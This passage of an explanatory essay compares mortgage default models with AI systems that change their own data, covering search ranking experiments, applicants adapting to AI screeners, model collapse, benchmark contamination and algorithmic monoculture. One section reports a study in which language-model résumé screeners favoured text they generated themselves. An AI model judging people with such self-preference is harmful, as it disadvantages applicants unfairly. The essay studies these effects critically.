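Using a model can also have the reverse effect and create "phenomena at odds with the model", which MacKenzie and Bamford call "counterperformativity". They describe three ways this can happen. First, traders who hedge with a model may disturb the prices it assumes, which is how MacKenzie and Bamford interpret the 1987 stock market crash. MacKenzie (2006) was more cautious and said only that the crash would be an example if hedging had made it worse. Second, people may game a model that serves as a rule, and the pair's example is the banking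 crisis of 2007 and 2008. Third, people may deliberately use a model to prevent what it describes, much as a school district hopes its predictions of failure will turn out wrong.

In machine learning, "performative" covers predictions whose effects make them either more or less accurate. The coin is performative in MacKenzie's sense, and the mortgage formula is counterperformative. Real default models may have been both, if their low predictions loosened screening, which raised defaults, but also pushed up house prices, which reduced them. These effects could have partly cancelled out during the boom, so a good record before 2006 is weak evidence that the models had no influence on lending.

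### What Lucas and Goodhart leave out, and what they add

In the Lucas critique, people respond to a policy rule. Performative prediction treats the model itself as that rule, so its weights affect the data it is later refitted on. We can then ask whether repeated refitting will converge, which the Lucas critique alone doesn't answer.

Goodhart's law is about regularities that break down. Performative prediction also includes regularities that become stronger because people rely on them, as in the coin example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that it doesn't require anyone to manipulate the prediction. For example, drivers who follow a traffic forecast can change the traffic without trying to make the forecast wrong.

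A default model also differs from an economic forecast because it makes a separate prediction for each borrower, not one for the whole economy. It can therefore change outcomes for one group but not another, and it can change the recorded facts about borrowers as well as whether they default. The table compares how the three ideas apply to events that happened, or may have happened, in the mortgage market.

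| Event | Lucas critique | Goodhart's law | Performative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors buy more loans because long-term government bonds are scarce, and lenders screen less | Yes | No | No |
| A model's low predictions raise the price of loans, and lenders screen less | Yes | Only loosely | Yes |
| Borrowers inflate their credit scores because lenders use them | Only while they adapt to the rule | Yes | Yes |
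| Low predictions make credit cheap, which pushes up house prices | Yes, if cheaper credit counts as a new rule | No | Yes |
| House prices fall for outside reasons | No | No | No |

The top row shows a serious gap in explaining the mortgage crisis through performative prediction, because growth in demand that no model caused changes the map D itself.

Lucas also offers a reason for the reaction. A distribution map records what data follow from each model but doesn't explain why, so it can't be used to predict how people will respond to a model unlike any they have already faced. An economist who knows what lenders earn from screening can at least try to work out how they would respond. The basic performative prediction framework also leaves out expectations, since people in it react to the current model and not to the one they expect next year.

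Performative prediction is a framework for minimizing a given loss function, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the loss function measures the right thing. If default within 24 months is a poor measure of whether a loan was worth making, a performative optimum may score better on that measure while the loans get worse. For example, lenders could move defaults into the third year by extending the low starting payment from 24 months to 30. The model's predictions of default within 24 months would be accurate, so retraining would have no errors to correct.

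## Which AI systems change the data they are trained or judged on?

A subprime lender gained when a model rated its loans as safer than they were, because investors then paid more for those loans. Many AI systems change the data they later receive even though nobody has such an incentive. Feedback is strategic if someone benefits from a favourable prediction and changes what they do or report to get it. It is mechanical if the data change only because people act on the model's output, or because the output itself becomes data.

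A single model can produce both mechanical and strategic feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give high-risk patients extra care, which keeps some of them well, so the model's next training data contain fewer readmissions among similar patients. This feedback is mechanical. But a patient who knows about the extra care could exaggerate her symptoms before she leaves, which is strategic. The difference matters because strategic people look for a model's weak points and can look again after every update.

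The table classifies four cases. Search and recommendation take up two rows because users and creators respond differently.

| Case | Who adapts | Data that change | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and recommendation | Users who follow the ranking | Clicks and viewing time | Mechanical |
| Search and recommendation | Creators who want a higher rank | Web pages and videos | Strategic |
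| Screening of job and loan applicants | Applicants | Applications and credit records | Strategic |
| Generated text in training data | Nobody needs to | The supply of text | Mechanical |
| Benchmarks | Developers who want a high score | Test scores | Strategic, partly mechanical |

### How far can a search engine move its users?

When a video site predicts that a viewer will like a video, it shows her the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. If she watches it, the site records a successful prediction. To find out how much of that success came from the prominent placement, the site has to show similar viewers something else.

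Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = the largest value, over all possible changes f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the data on person u under the present algorithm, such as the minutes she spends on one kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that data would be after change f to the algorithm. Suppose a change would make half of a site's viewers watch ten minutes more a day and the other half ten minutes less. Total viewing would stay the same, but the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) would be ten minutes, so the site's performative power is at least ten minutes. Nobody can test every possible change, but the measured effect of any one change gives a lower bound on performative power.

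Performative power indicates how much a company could gain by steering people in addition to learning about them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little of it can do almost as well by fitting its model to existing data. They also study a theoretical market in which people need effort or money to change their own data. A monopoly can have a lot of power there, because people will go to as much trouble or expense as the service is worth to them to satisfy its model. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because anyone can switch instead of adapting. Few real services are perfect substitutes, so competition will usually reduce this power without removing it.

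Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound for online search. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. It never added anything, and it took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Participants who repeated a search got the same arrangement again.

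From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. Almost 99 percent were on Google. The top ordinary result got 43 percent of clicks when the extension left the page alone, and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. The table shows how much of its traffic the top result lost in several comparisons.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
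|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and moved down one place | 53% |
| Shopping box and advertisements added, and moved down one place | 66% |

The last four rows are less certain because they come only from searches for which Google would have shown a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. The researchers chose these comparisons because of an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival shopping services down the page while displaying its own in prominent boxes.

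In every arrangement, the result that the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. If a search engine's operators treated clicks as proof of relevance, the clicks would support whichever ranking they used. But the result itself also affected clicks, since the one Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

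This is unusually good evidence that an algorithm causes a change in its data, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. Mortgage researchers had no such evidence because nobody randomly assigned default models to lenders. But there were only 85 participants, whom the researchers had approached personally or by e-mail. The Commission's case file adds some support, reporting a similar effect in Britain for a fall of two places. The data also predate the general release of Google's AI-written summaries, which now appear above many results and may have changed where people click.

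The experiment covers only the first half of a feedback loop, because nobody retrained a ranking model on the altered clicks. The researchers also assumed that rearranging the results of one search did not affect how people behaved in later ones. This is reasonable for small changes, but it means the experiment can't measure the effect of users gradually losing trust in a search engine. The Commission's investigation encountered this problem with larger changes, and an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the results had become so much worse.

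Searchers gain nothing from a web page's high rank, so their clicks are mechanical feedback. Page owners do gain from it, so they have a reason to adapt. Hardt and colleagues give the example of video makers who adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit a site's model. They analyse this response only in theory, and the search experiment did not measure it, so the 44 percent figure does not show how strongly creators adapt.

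### Do applicants change what they submit?

Applicants for loans and jobs resemble mortgage lenders more closely than searchers do, because they know that a decision depends on their file and they can change parts of it. An old example comes from credit scoring in the United States, where a card holder can add someone else to her account as an authorized user. Scoring models have traditionally treated that account as the user's own. This helps people who share a card with a husband or wife, but it also allowed companies to sell "piggybacking", in which a stranger with a long, clean payment record adds a paying customer to her account without the customer ever receiving a card.

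*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one such account would move 28 percent of subprime borrowers and 35 percent of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit category. The estimate shows how far piggybacking could move a score but doesn't measure how many people used it, so it is not evidence that the practice caused much of the mortgage crisis.

FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. Critics warned that this might break Regulation B, an American rule against discrimination in lending, because credit records don't show which users are spouses. FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Some borrowers had paid to be added to accounts to look more creditworthy, but for other borrowers the accounts were useful information. Ignoring them would have made no statistically detectable difference to the model's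 overall accuracy, but would have made predictions significantly worse for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

In interviews for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), digital lenders in Kenya also said they fear that borrowers will "game your system" to qualify for larger loans. The interviews show that these companies expect gaming, but not how much of it happens.

For job applicants, the most direct evidence comes from the 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025). They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. In one experiment, participants rated their approach to tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher meant more analytical. The average was 5.42 among participants who were not being assessed, 5.60 among those who expected a human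 assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Compared with no assessment, the increase was more than twice as large for an AI assessor as for a human one.

A shift of a quarter of a point can matter near a cutoff. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27 percent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people's answers also vary from day to day, and some people would have crossed the cutoff anyway. It also depends on the cutoff, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

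Most participants were online volunteers, and many only imagined they were applying for something. In a more realistic version, 1,789 people ranked eight words that described them, and the result determined whether they could join a paid research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them still placed the analytical words higher. The researchers also advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork and received 278 usable applications. Freelancers who expected an AI rated themselves 4.41 on the analytical scale, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. However, the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. They also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The more these applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion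 accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation.

This evidence supports a real but fairly small response. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they acted on a general belief that such systems value analysis over feeling. The effect reversed when the researchers asked people to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to consider emotion and intuition. Those people presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human to assess them.

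The distribution map makes the data depend on the parameters of the deployed model, so it doesn't fit well when applicants react to the mere fact that an employer uses AI. Two employers with very different models could receive identically slanted applications just because both had disclosed that they used AI. An employer's applications could also change after a news story about AI, even if its model stayed the same. Retraining would then adjust the model to public opinion about AI rather than to applicants' response to its parameters.

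### When an AI writes the cover letter

Large language models, AI systems that generate text, have changed applications in another way. A carefully written letter used to show that the applicant had put effort into it, but a model can now produce one in seconds. The best measurements of this change come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the site gave workers on certain paid plans a button that wrote the letter for them. Employers could not see who had used it.

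Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications to 114,244 jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how closely each cover letter matched the wording of the job post, and compared workers who had access to a button that wrote the letter with AI to those who did not. Nearly two thirds of eligible workers tried the button, and it produced about 17 percent of all letters. Using it raised a letter's match with the job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters matched least gained the most, so letters became more alike.

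Employers soon paid less attention to tailored letters. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52 percent. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, possibly because they knew the applicant pool better and were more aware that letters had changed. The correlation between replies and the site's score for a worker's past jobs rose by 22 percent, which favours established workers over newcomers, who have no past jobs to show.

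Tailored letters lost value even for workers who wrote their own, because employers could not tell them from generated ones. Mortgage investors similarly could not tell a carefully screened loan from a carelessly screened one with the same file. The correlation had already fallen within the first month, whereas a mortgage investor had to wait two years for a full record of defaults.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of coding jobs on the same site, shows that the letters themselves had become less informative, which suggests that the weaker link between letters and replies was not due only to employers' suspicion. Before language models spread, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the worker's price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. More tailored letters also predicted whether a worker would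 complete the job successfully, but they stopped doing so after language models spread. Among letters written with the site's own tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert's best-known result comes from a simulation. They built a mathematical model of the site, fitted it to data from before language models, and then removed the letters. In the simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The researchers inferred ability from bids and effort, and a market with no informative letters is an extreme case. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs after the button appeared. The two findings are compatible, because employers could hire the same number of people while choosing worse ones. In the simulation, the overall hiring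 rate fell by only 1.5 percent, a change that would be easy to miss.

Human employers read these letters, so the letters changed because they had become easier to write, not because an AI was reading them. In Lucas's terms, this is closer to a change in technology than a change in policy. It shows how quickly a recorded fact can lose its meaning, but it isn't evidence that an AI screener changed its own data.

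An AI screener could nonetheless make the problem worse, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). In the study, several language models rewrote 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and then chose between versions. The models favoured their own writing over the human version, even after controlling for quality. The measured bias was between 67 and 82 percent for the major models. Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over those of Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models.

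Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The study involved no real hiring, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. The results show that applicants would benefit from adapting to the employer's model, but the study did not observe any applicants doing so.

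If good and bad candidates all started using the employer's model to write their résumés, the screener's preference for that model's style would stop helping anyone in particular, and the résumés would contain less information about who can do the job. Retraining the screener on past shortlists would strengthen the preference rather than correct it, because the shortlists already reflect it. The employer would need records of how well people did the job, and it has those only for the people it hired.

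### What happens when models learn from other models' text?

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the web, where people now publish a lot of writing generated by models. A later model may so learn partly from the output of earlier ones. This feedback is mechanical because it can happen without anyone trying to influence the later model, as when someone posts a generated product description just to sell the product.

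Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Quality fell from one generation to the next, a decline the researchers call "model collapse". By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

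When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it. A model trained on such a sample can't write about the village, so later models can't learn about it either. Common facts survive much longer because nearly every sample includes them.

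The result depends heavily on whether the original text is kept. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, quality fell only slightly. In their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody deletes the old web when new pages appear, so a realistic experiment should add generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. When they did this with small models of text, images and molecules, the collapse did not occur.

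A calculation shows why. Suppose the first model estimates an average height from 100 real people. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. Each new sample adds a random error of about the same size. If each model learns only from the latest sample, the errors add up. If each model learns from all the samples so far, the tenth sample makes up only a tenth of the data, so its error has a tenth of the effect. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

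| Number of models so far | Each learns from the latest sample only | Each learns from all samples so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

In the right-hand column, the error is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression, a method for fitting a line to data.

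Their reply convincingly rebuts the claim that collapse is inevitable, but the error still rises by up to 64 percent in this example, and each round needs more data and computing power than the last. If a developer trained on a fixed amount of text from a growing web, the share written by people would shrink. However, people keep writing, and they usually publish only the generated text they like. Neither experiment includes that selection, which could remove many errors or favour text that is merely pleasant to read.

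*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) uses words that suddenly became common in medical abstracts to estimate that language models helped write at least 13.5 percent of those published in 2024. Scientists presumably checked most of this text, unlike the raw model output that Shumailov and colleagues used.

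Generated text can even help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given level of accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text. The study covers only one round of training, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over several.

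The evidence for collapse comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on model output, with little or no fresh human text. None of these studies shows that a commercial model has become worse because of generated text on the web. Developers also have an advantage over mortgage lenders, because they can keep text from before 2022 and train on it again. A lender could keep its loan files from 1997, but they were less useful for predicting defaults in 2006 because the borrowers were different people.

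### Benchmarks as targets

Developers judge AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. A high score attracts customers and investors, so developers benefit from it much as issuers benefited from a good rating for their pools of mortgages. A higher score doesn't always mean a better model, because a developer can also raise it by training the model on similar problems, choosing which results to publish, or accidentally training on the test itself.

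Scores on SWE-bench Verified show how hard it is to separate coding ability from exposure to the problems during training and from faulty tests. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a system passes a problem if its code satisfies a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

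That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A good programmer who has never seen the official solution to such a problem may fail it, while a system that remembers the solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore indicate better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI picked the problems that models found hard, so the share of faulty tests among the other 362 may well be lower.

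The problems and their solutions were on public websites, so a developer that collected text from the whole web would collect them too, without any intent to cheat. This part of the feedback is mechanical, but it becomes strategic if a developer notices the overlap and leaves it in because the scores look good. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell whether the developer did this.

Selective reporting is more clearly strategic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released the Llama 4 models.

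Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even when all the versions are equally good. If each version's measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it happens even when every score is reported honestly. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be real.

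Large developers received far more data than others on the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain from such data. A model trained on a mixture with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons on a related test, and one trained on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The experiment shows how much such training can raise a score on similar questions, but not how much of any company's published score came from it. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer could submit models for private testing.

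## Which lessons from mortgages hold for AI, and what can be done?

Investors who relied on default models in 2005 had good test results to support them, as do most companies that deploy AI systems today. The mortgage case suggests that such results can mislead. It also suggests four other lessons, about lost information, slow outcomes, old data and shared models. Each lesson holds only under a condition that some AI systems meet and others don't.

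### A good fit to past data does not certify a model that people act on

This lesson needs two things. People must act on the predictions, and the new predictions must differ from those that guided decisions when the data came in. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* works out a simple case, in which the average outcome for a person with recorded facts x is

g(x) + α × prediction

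Here g(x) is what the facts alone would lead to, and α is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. An analyst fits a forecast to data from the time of an old model, and a bank then deploys a new one. With squared error, the change of model increases the forecast's average loss by

α² × average of (old prediction − new prediction)²

Suppose a borrower whose predicted risk rises by 10 percentage points pays more interest and becomes 2 points more likely to default, so α is 0.2. If the new model's predictions are 10 points higher than the old one's for every borrower, a forecast fitted to the old data will be 2 points too low for all of them.

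The extra loss is zero if nobody acts on the predictions or if the two models agree. Weather forecasts and minor updates to a system already in use therefore cause little or no extra loss. The loss is often larger for systems that rank, screen or triage people, and the danger is greatest when a company deploys its first model or replaces a model with a very different one.

Good results after deployment can mislead too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. Doctors may respond to a prediction of death by withdrawing life-saving treatment. Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, 60 of whom would die even with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and every patient dies, the records will show 100 correct predictions.

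### Errors gather where unrecorded information used to matter

This can happen only if somebody knew things that the data leave out, acted on them, and stopped doing so once the model came into use. The mortgage evidence is mixed. Default models made larger errors on low-documentation loans, but Palmer found only weak signs that unrecorded differences between borrowers explained much of the default wave. It is reasonable to look for errors where the data omit such information, but nobody has shown that errors are always concentrated there.

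Mortgage lending has since provided a new case that could meet the condition. Automated valuation models estimate a house's price almost instantly from sources such as public records, without a visit from an appraiser, who could notice problems such as a damp wall. Kiefer and Mayock report that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began to waive full appraisals for some loans in 2016 and 2017, although only about 3.7 percent of the loans submitted to Freddie Mac's system in January 2018 qualified. In October 2019, federal regulators raised the loan size above which their own rules require a full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. By one estimate, that increased the exempt share of the transactions those rules cover from 56 to 72 percent. If the valuation models learned from prices that appraisers had checked, they may be less accurate for houses without an appraisal.

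A hiring system meets the condition if recruiters used to phone former employers and no longer do. A video recommender mostly doesn't, since nobody used to pick videos for each viewer by hand. Before deploying a model, a company can ask its staff to record, for a sample of cases, when they decided against what the file suggested and why. Switching to the model will probably lose the most information in the kinds of cases where staff often did this. Keeping these records takes staff time and has to happen before the staff leave.

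### Retraining lags when outcomes arrive slowly

The lesson from mortgages applies to AI when behaviour changes faster than outcomes can be observed. Suppose the true default rate rises by 3 percentage points a year. If each outcome takes two years to observe, the predictions of a model refitted on the latest complete records will be about 6 points too low. If each outcome takes a week, they will be about 0.06 points too low.

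AI systems differ greatly in how soon the outcomes of their decisions can be measured. A search engine records a click within seconds, but an employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee is any good. Some systems get quick feedback, but not on the outcome that matters. A video site can record today whether a viewer watched to the end, but it takes months to find out whether she got tired of the site and left. If the site retrains its model every night on viewing time, the model may stay up to date on a measure that has little to do with whether she stays.

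Quick retraining can also speed up a bad loop. Suppose a voice assistant understands people with a certain accent poorly, so they stop using it. The next version has fewer recordings of them to learn from and understands them even less well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this a sampling feedback loop, and in extreme cases a group disappears from the training data. A company that retrains daily reaches that point sooner than one that retrains once a year.

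### More history can hurt by mixing regimes

Rajan and colleagues warned that a longer record would combine loans that lenders had made under different incentives. But Kiefer and Mayock's logistic regressions improved when fitted to a mix of good and bad years, so old data are not always harmful. Whether they help depends on how much the old regime differs from the new one, relative to how uncertain the new data are on their own.

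Suppose a lender has 10,000 old loans, of which 7.1 percent defaulted, and 500 new ones made under looser screening. If the true default rate for new loans is 12 percent, pooling all the loans gives an estimate of about 7.3 percent, 4.7 points too low. An estimate from the new loans alone would typically be within about 1.5 points of the true rate, so the lender should leave the old loans out. If the true new rate is only 7.6 percent, the pooled estimate is off by about half a point, while an estimate from the new loans alone would typically be off by more than a point, so including the old loans helps.

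Many AI developers are better placed than this lender because they get enough recent data to drop the rest. They can also log which version of the model was running when each record came in. An analyst can then estimate how the versions differed and still use the old data for everything that stayed the same. Mortgage records rarely allowed this because they didn't show how lenders had screened borrowers. The lesson applies to AI systems mainly when outcome data is scarce or when nobody kept track of what was deployed.

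### One shared model makes errors coincide

In mortgages, two of the main rating agencies assumed similar correlations between mortgage securities, so their ratings were wrong at the same time. In AI, researchers call reliance on the same model by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". It can do harm even if the shared model is a good one. Suppose a capable applicant applies to five employers. If each employer judges her independently and wrongly rejects her 10 percent of the time, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model that wrongly rejects her 5 percent of the time, that chance is 1 in 20.

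| | Five separate judgments | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given employer wrongly rejects her | 10% | 5% |
| Average number of wrong rejections | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that all five reject her | 0.001% | 5% |

The shared model makes half as many mistakes, but it is 5,000 times as likely to result in every employer rejecting her. Each employer is right to prefer the shared model, so the problem is hard to solve by asking employers to choose more carefully.

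Employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when firms hiring from the same pool of candidates all adopt one algorithm, their combined choices can get worse, even without a crisis and even though the algorithm would be more accurate for each firm alone. A firm that chooses second from a shared ranking gets the next name on the same list, mistakes included. If it ranked the candidates itself, it might find a good one whom the shared ranking had placed too low.

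Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one public set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they guessed at random among three wrong options. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

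Of the five lessons, this one carries over to AI most easily, because it requires only that many people rely on similar models. But models that agree on test questions may not agree on applicants. Employers give their models different instructions and set different cutoffs, and Xu and colleagues found that language models did not all favour the same résumés. Researchers would have to study real employers to measure how often applicants get the same wrong answer everywhere.

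### What is easier with AI than with mortgages

A company that owns both a model and the website where people use it can randomly assign users to different versions. Nobody in the mortgage market could do that, because no company controlled the whole chain. Because a search or video company can run these experiments and see the outcomes quickly, it can learn more about its own influence in a month than mortgage researchers learned in ten years.

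Feedback is also easier to correct for when nobody has a motive to fool the model. If users tend to click whatever a site puts at the top, the site can measure that tendency once and allow for it, and the correction should last for a while. But feedback that benefits nobody may go unnoticed for years, whereas a bank that fears fraud looks for it.

Many AI products lack these advantages. In an arrangement much like the subprime chain, a firm that sells a hiring model to a thousand employers may never learn how well the people hired performed, and the employers can't see how the model works.

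### Designing a model for the response it will cause

A modeller who knows how people will respond to a model can choose weights that still work after they respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, developed a method for this and tried it on about 1,500 people in Kenya. Digital lenders there judge borrowers partly by how they use their phones, such as how many calls they make, so a borrower who knows this can make more calls.

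In their model, the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change, so a person moves a recorded fact by

β / c

where β is the model's weight on the fact and c measures how costly it is for her to change. Her score therefore rises by β²/c. If everyone had the same c, all scores would rise equally and the lender could subtract the increase. The damage comes from differences between people. Suppose half of all borrowers can easily send more texts and the other half can't. With a weight of 2, the first half send 20 extra texts and gain 40 points over equally good borrowers. With a weight of 1, they send 10 extra texts and gain 10 points. Halving the weight cuts the distortion to a quarter, so the method shifts weight from habits that are easy to change to those that are hard to change.

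To apply this, the researchers had to find out how easily people change each habit. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers paid them to change particular habits. Later they offered participants money if a decision rule classified them favourably, and told some of them exactly how the rule worked. When people knew the rules, rules that accounted for manipulation predicted better than rules fitted in the usual way.

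This experiment is evidence from real people that a rule designed around how people will respond to it can work, whereas Perdomo and colleagues used simulated borrowers. But the rewards were small, and the rules did not decide whether participants got a loan. A lender would also have to pay for such an experiment and repeat it whenever somebody found an easier way to game the rule, such as an app that sends texts automatically. Even then, the rule is somewhat less accurate for people who don't change their behavior, because it puts less weight on facts that are informative but easy to fake.

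Like Hennessy and Goodhart's approach, the method would have done little about lenders that stopped interviewing applicants.

### Measuring the response

A company that doesn't know how people will respond to a model can release it in stages. It picks some regions or customers at random to get the model first and compares them with those still waiting. House prices and news stories affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the model.

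When outcomes are slow and rare, this takes many cases and a long wait. Suppose a lender's old rules lead to a 10 percent default rate, and it wants to know whether a new model raises the rate to 12 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase by the usual statistical standard, it needs about 3,800 borrowers in each group. To detect a rise to 11 percent, it needs about 14,700. It would then wait two years for the results.

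The unit of randomization matters even more. If a lender randomly assigns individual borrowers to the new model, it can learn how a higher interest rate affects them. It won't learn what happens when a whole lender dismisses its loan officers, because no lender does that for only a random subset of its customers. Investors would have had to use different models for different lenders to measure that effect, and different models in different cities to learn whether a model pushes up house prices. Randomizing larger groups leaves fewer of them to compare, and the wider effects were the ones people worried about most in 2006.

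Random assignment also means deliberately treating some people worse. This does little harm when a search engine swaps two results for a few seconds, but a great deal of harm when a bank overcharges a borrower for 30 years. A bank would therefore have to vary its charges only slightly, which would make the effects harder to detect.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines what a company can learn without a formal experiment. It proposes storing each prediction with the recorded facts and the outcome, then fitting a second model that uses the prediction as an input. This model estimates what would happen to a person with the same facts if she got a different prediction. In principle, the company could then compare new models before deploying any of them.

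Storing the predictions is necessary but not enough. Suppose a bank predicts 8 percent for every loan with a loan-to-value ratio of 80, and 9 percent of them default. It predicts 12 percent for every loan with a ratio of 90, charges more interest, and 14 percent default. The smaller down payment might explain the whole gap of 5 points, or the higher interest rate might explain part of it. The bank can't tell, because no loan with a ratio of 90 ever received a prediction of 8. The same thing happens whenever the facts completely determine the prediction, unless one of three conditions holds:

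1. The predictions contain some randomness. If the bank adds a small random amount to each prediction, borrowers with identical files will get slightly different ones. Some companies already do this to protect privacy.
2. The deployed model is more complicated than the real relationship between facts and outcomes. It may then give 11 percent to one file and 13 percent to a nearly identical one for no good reason. If true risk changes smoothly, such accidents serve almost as well as deliberate randomness.
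3. The predictions come in steps. If a bank sorts borrowers into grades, those just above and just below a boundary have similar files but get different treatment.

The dispute over credit scores around 620 shows the limits of comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, because a jump in defaults there doesn't explain why lenders treated the two groups differently. The method estimates the effect of a prediction as people currently use it, and that effect can change if they use it differently.

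The researchers also assume that a prediction affects only the outcome, not the recorded facts. This is sensible for a patient's age but wrong for a loan file that the borrower edits after seeing her score. They leave for later work the case in which one person's prediction affects somebody else, which includes any effect of cheap credit on house prices.

Storing the predictions costs very little. A bank that archives each version of its model can also recompute old predictions from old loan files, provided the predictions involved no randomness. The loan records that researchers use were not designed to preserve predictions. The fields that Kiefer and Mayock list for their data include the FICO score that the lender used, which is itself a prediction, but not any rating agency's estimate of the loan's risk.

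### Changing what people gain

If lenders grew careless because they sold their loans, requiring them to keep some of the risk addresses the cause directly. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to write such a rule. It took effect for home-loan securities in December 2015 and for others a year later. The company that assembles the securities must generally keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk.

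The firm that assembles a deal may keep 5 percent of every layer, the bottom layer, or a combination. These options create very different incentives. Suppose a lender assembles its own deal, and the $100,000 pool loses 3.5 percent if the lender has screened its borrowers and 6 percent if it has not.

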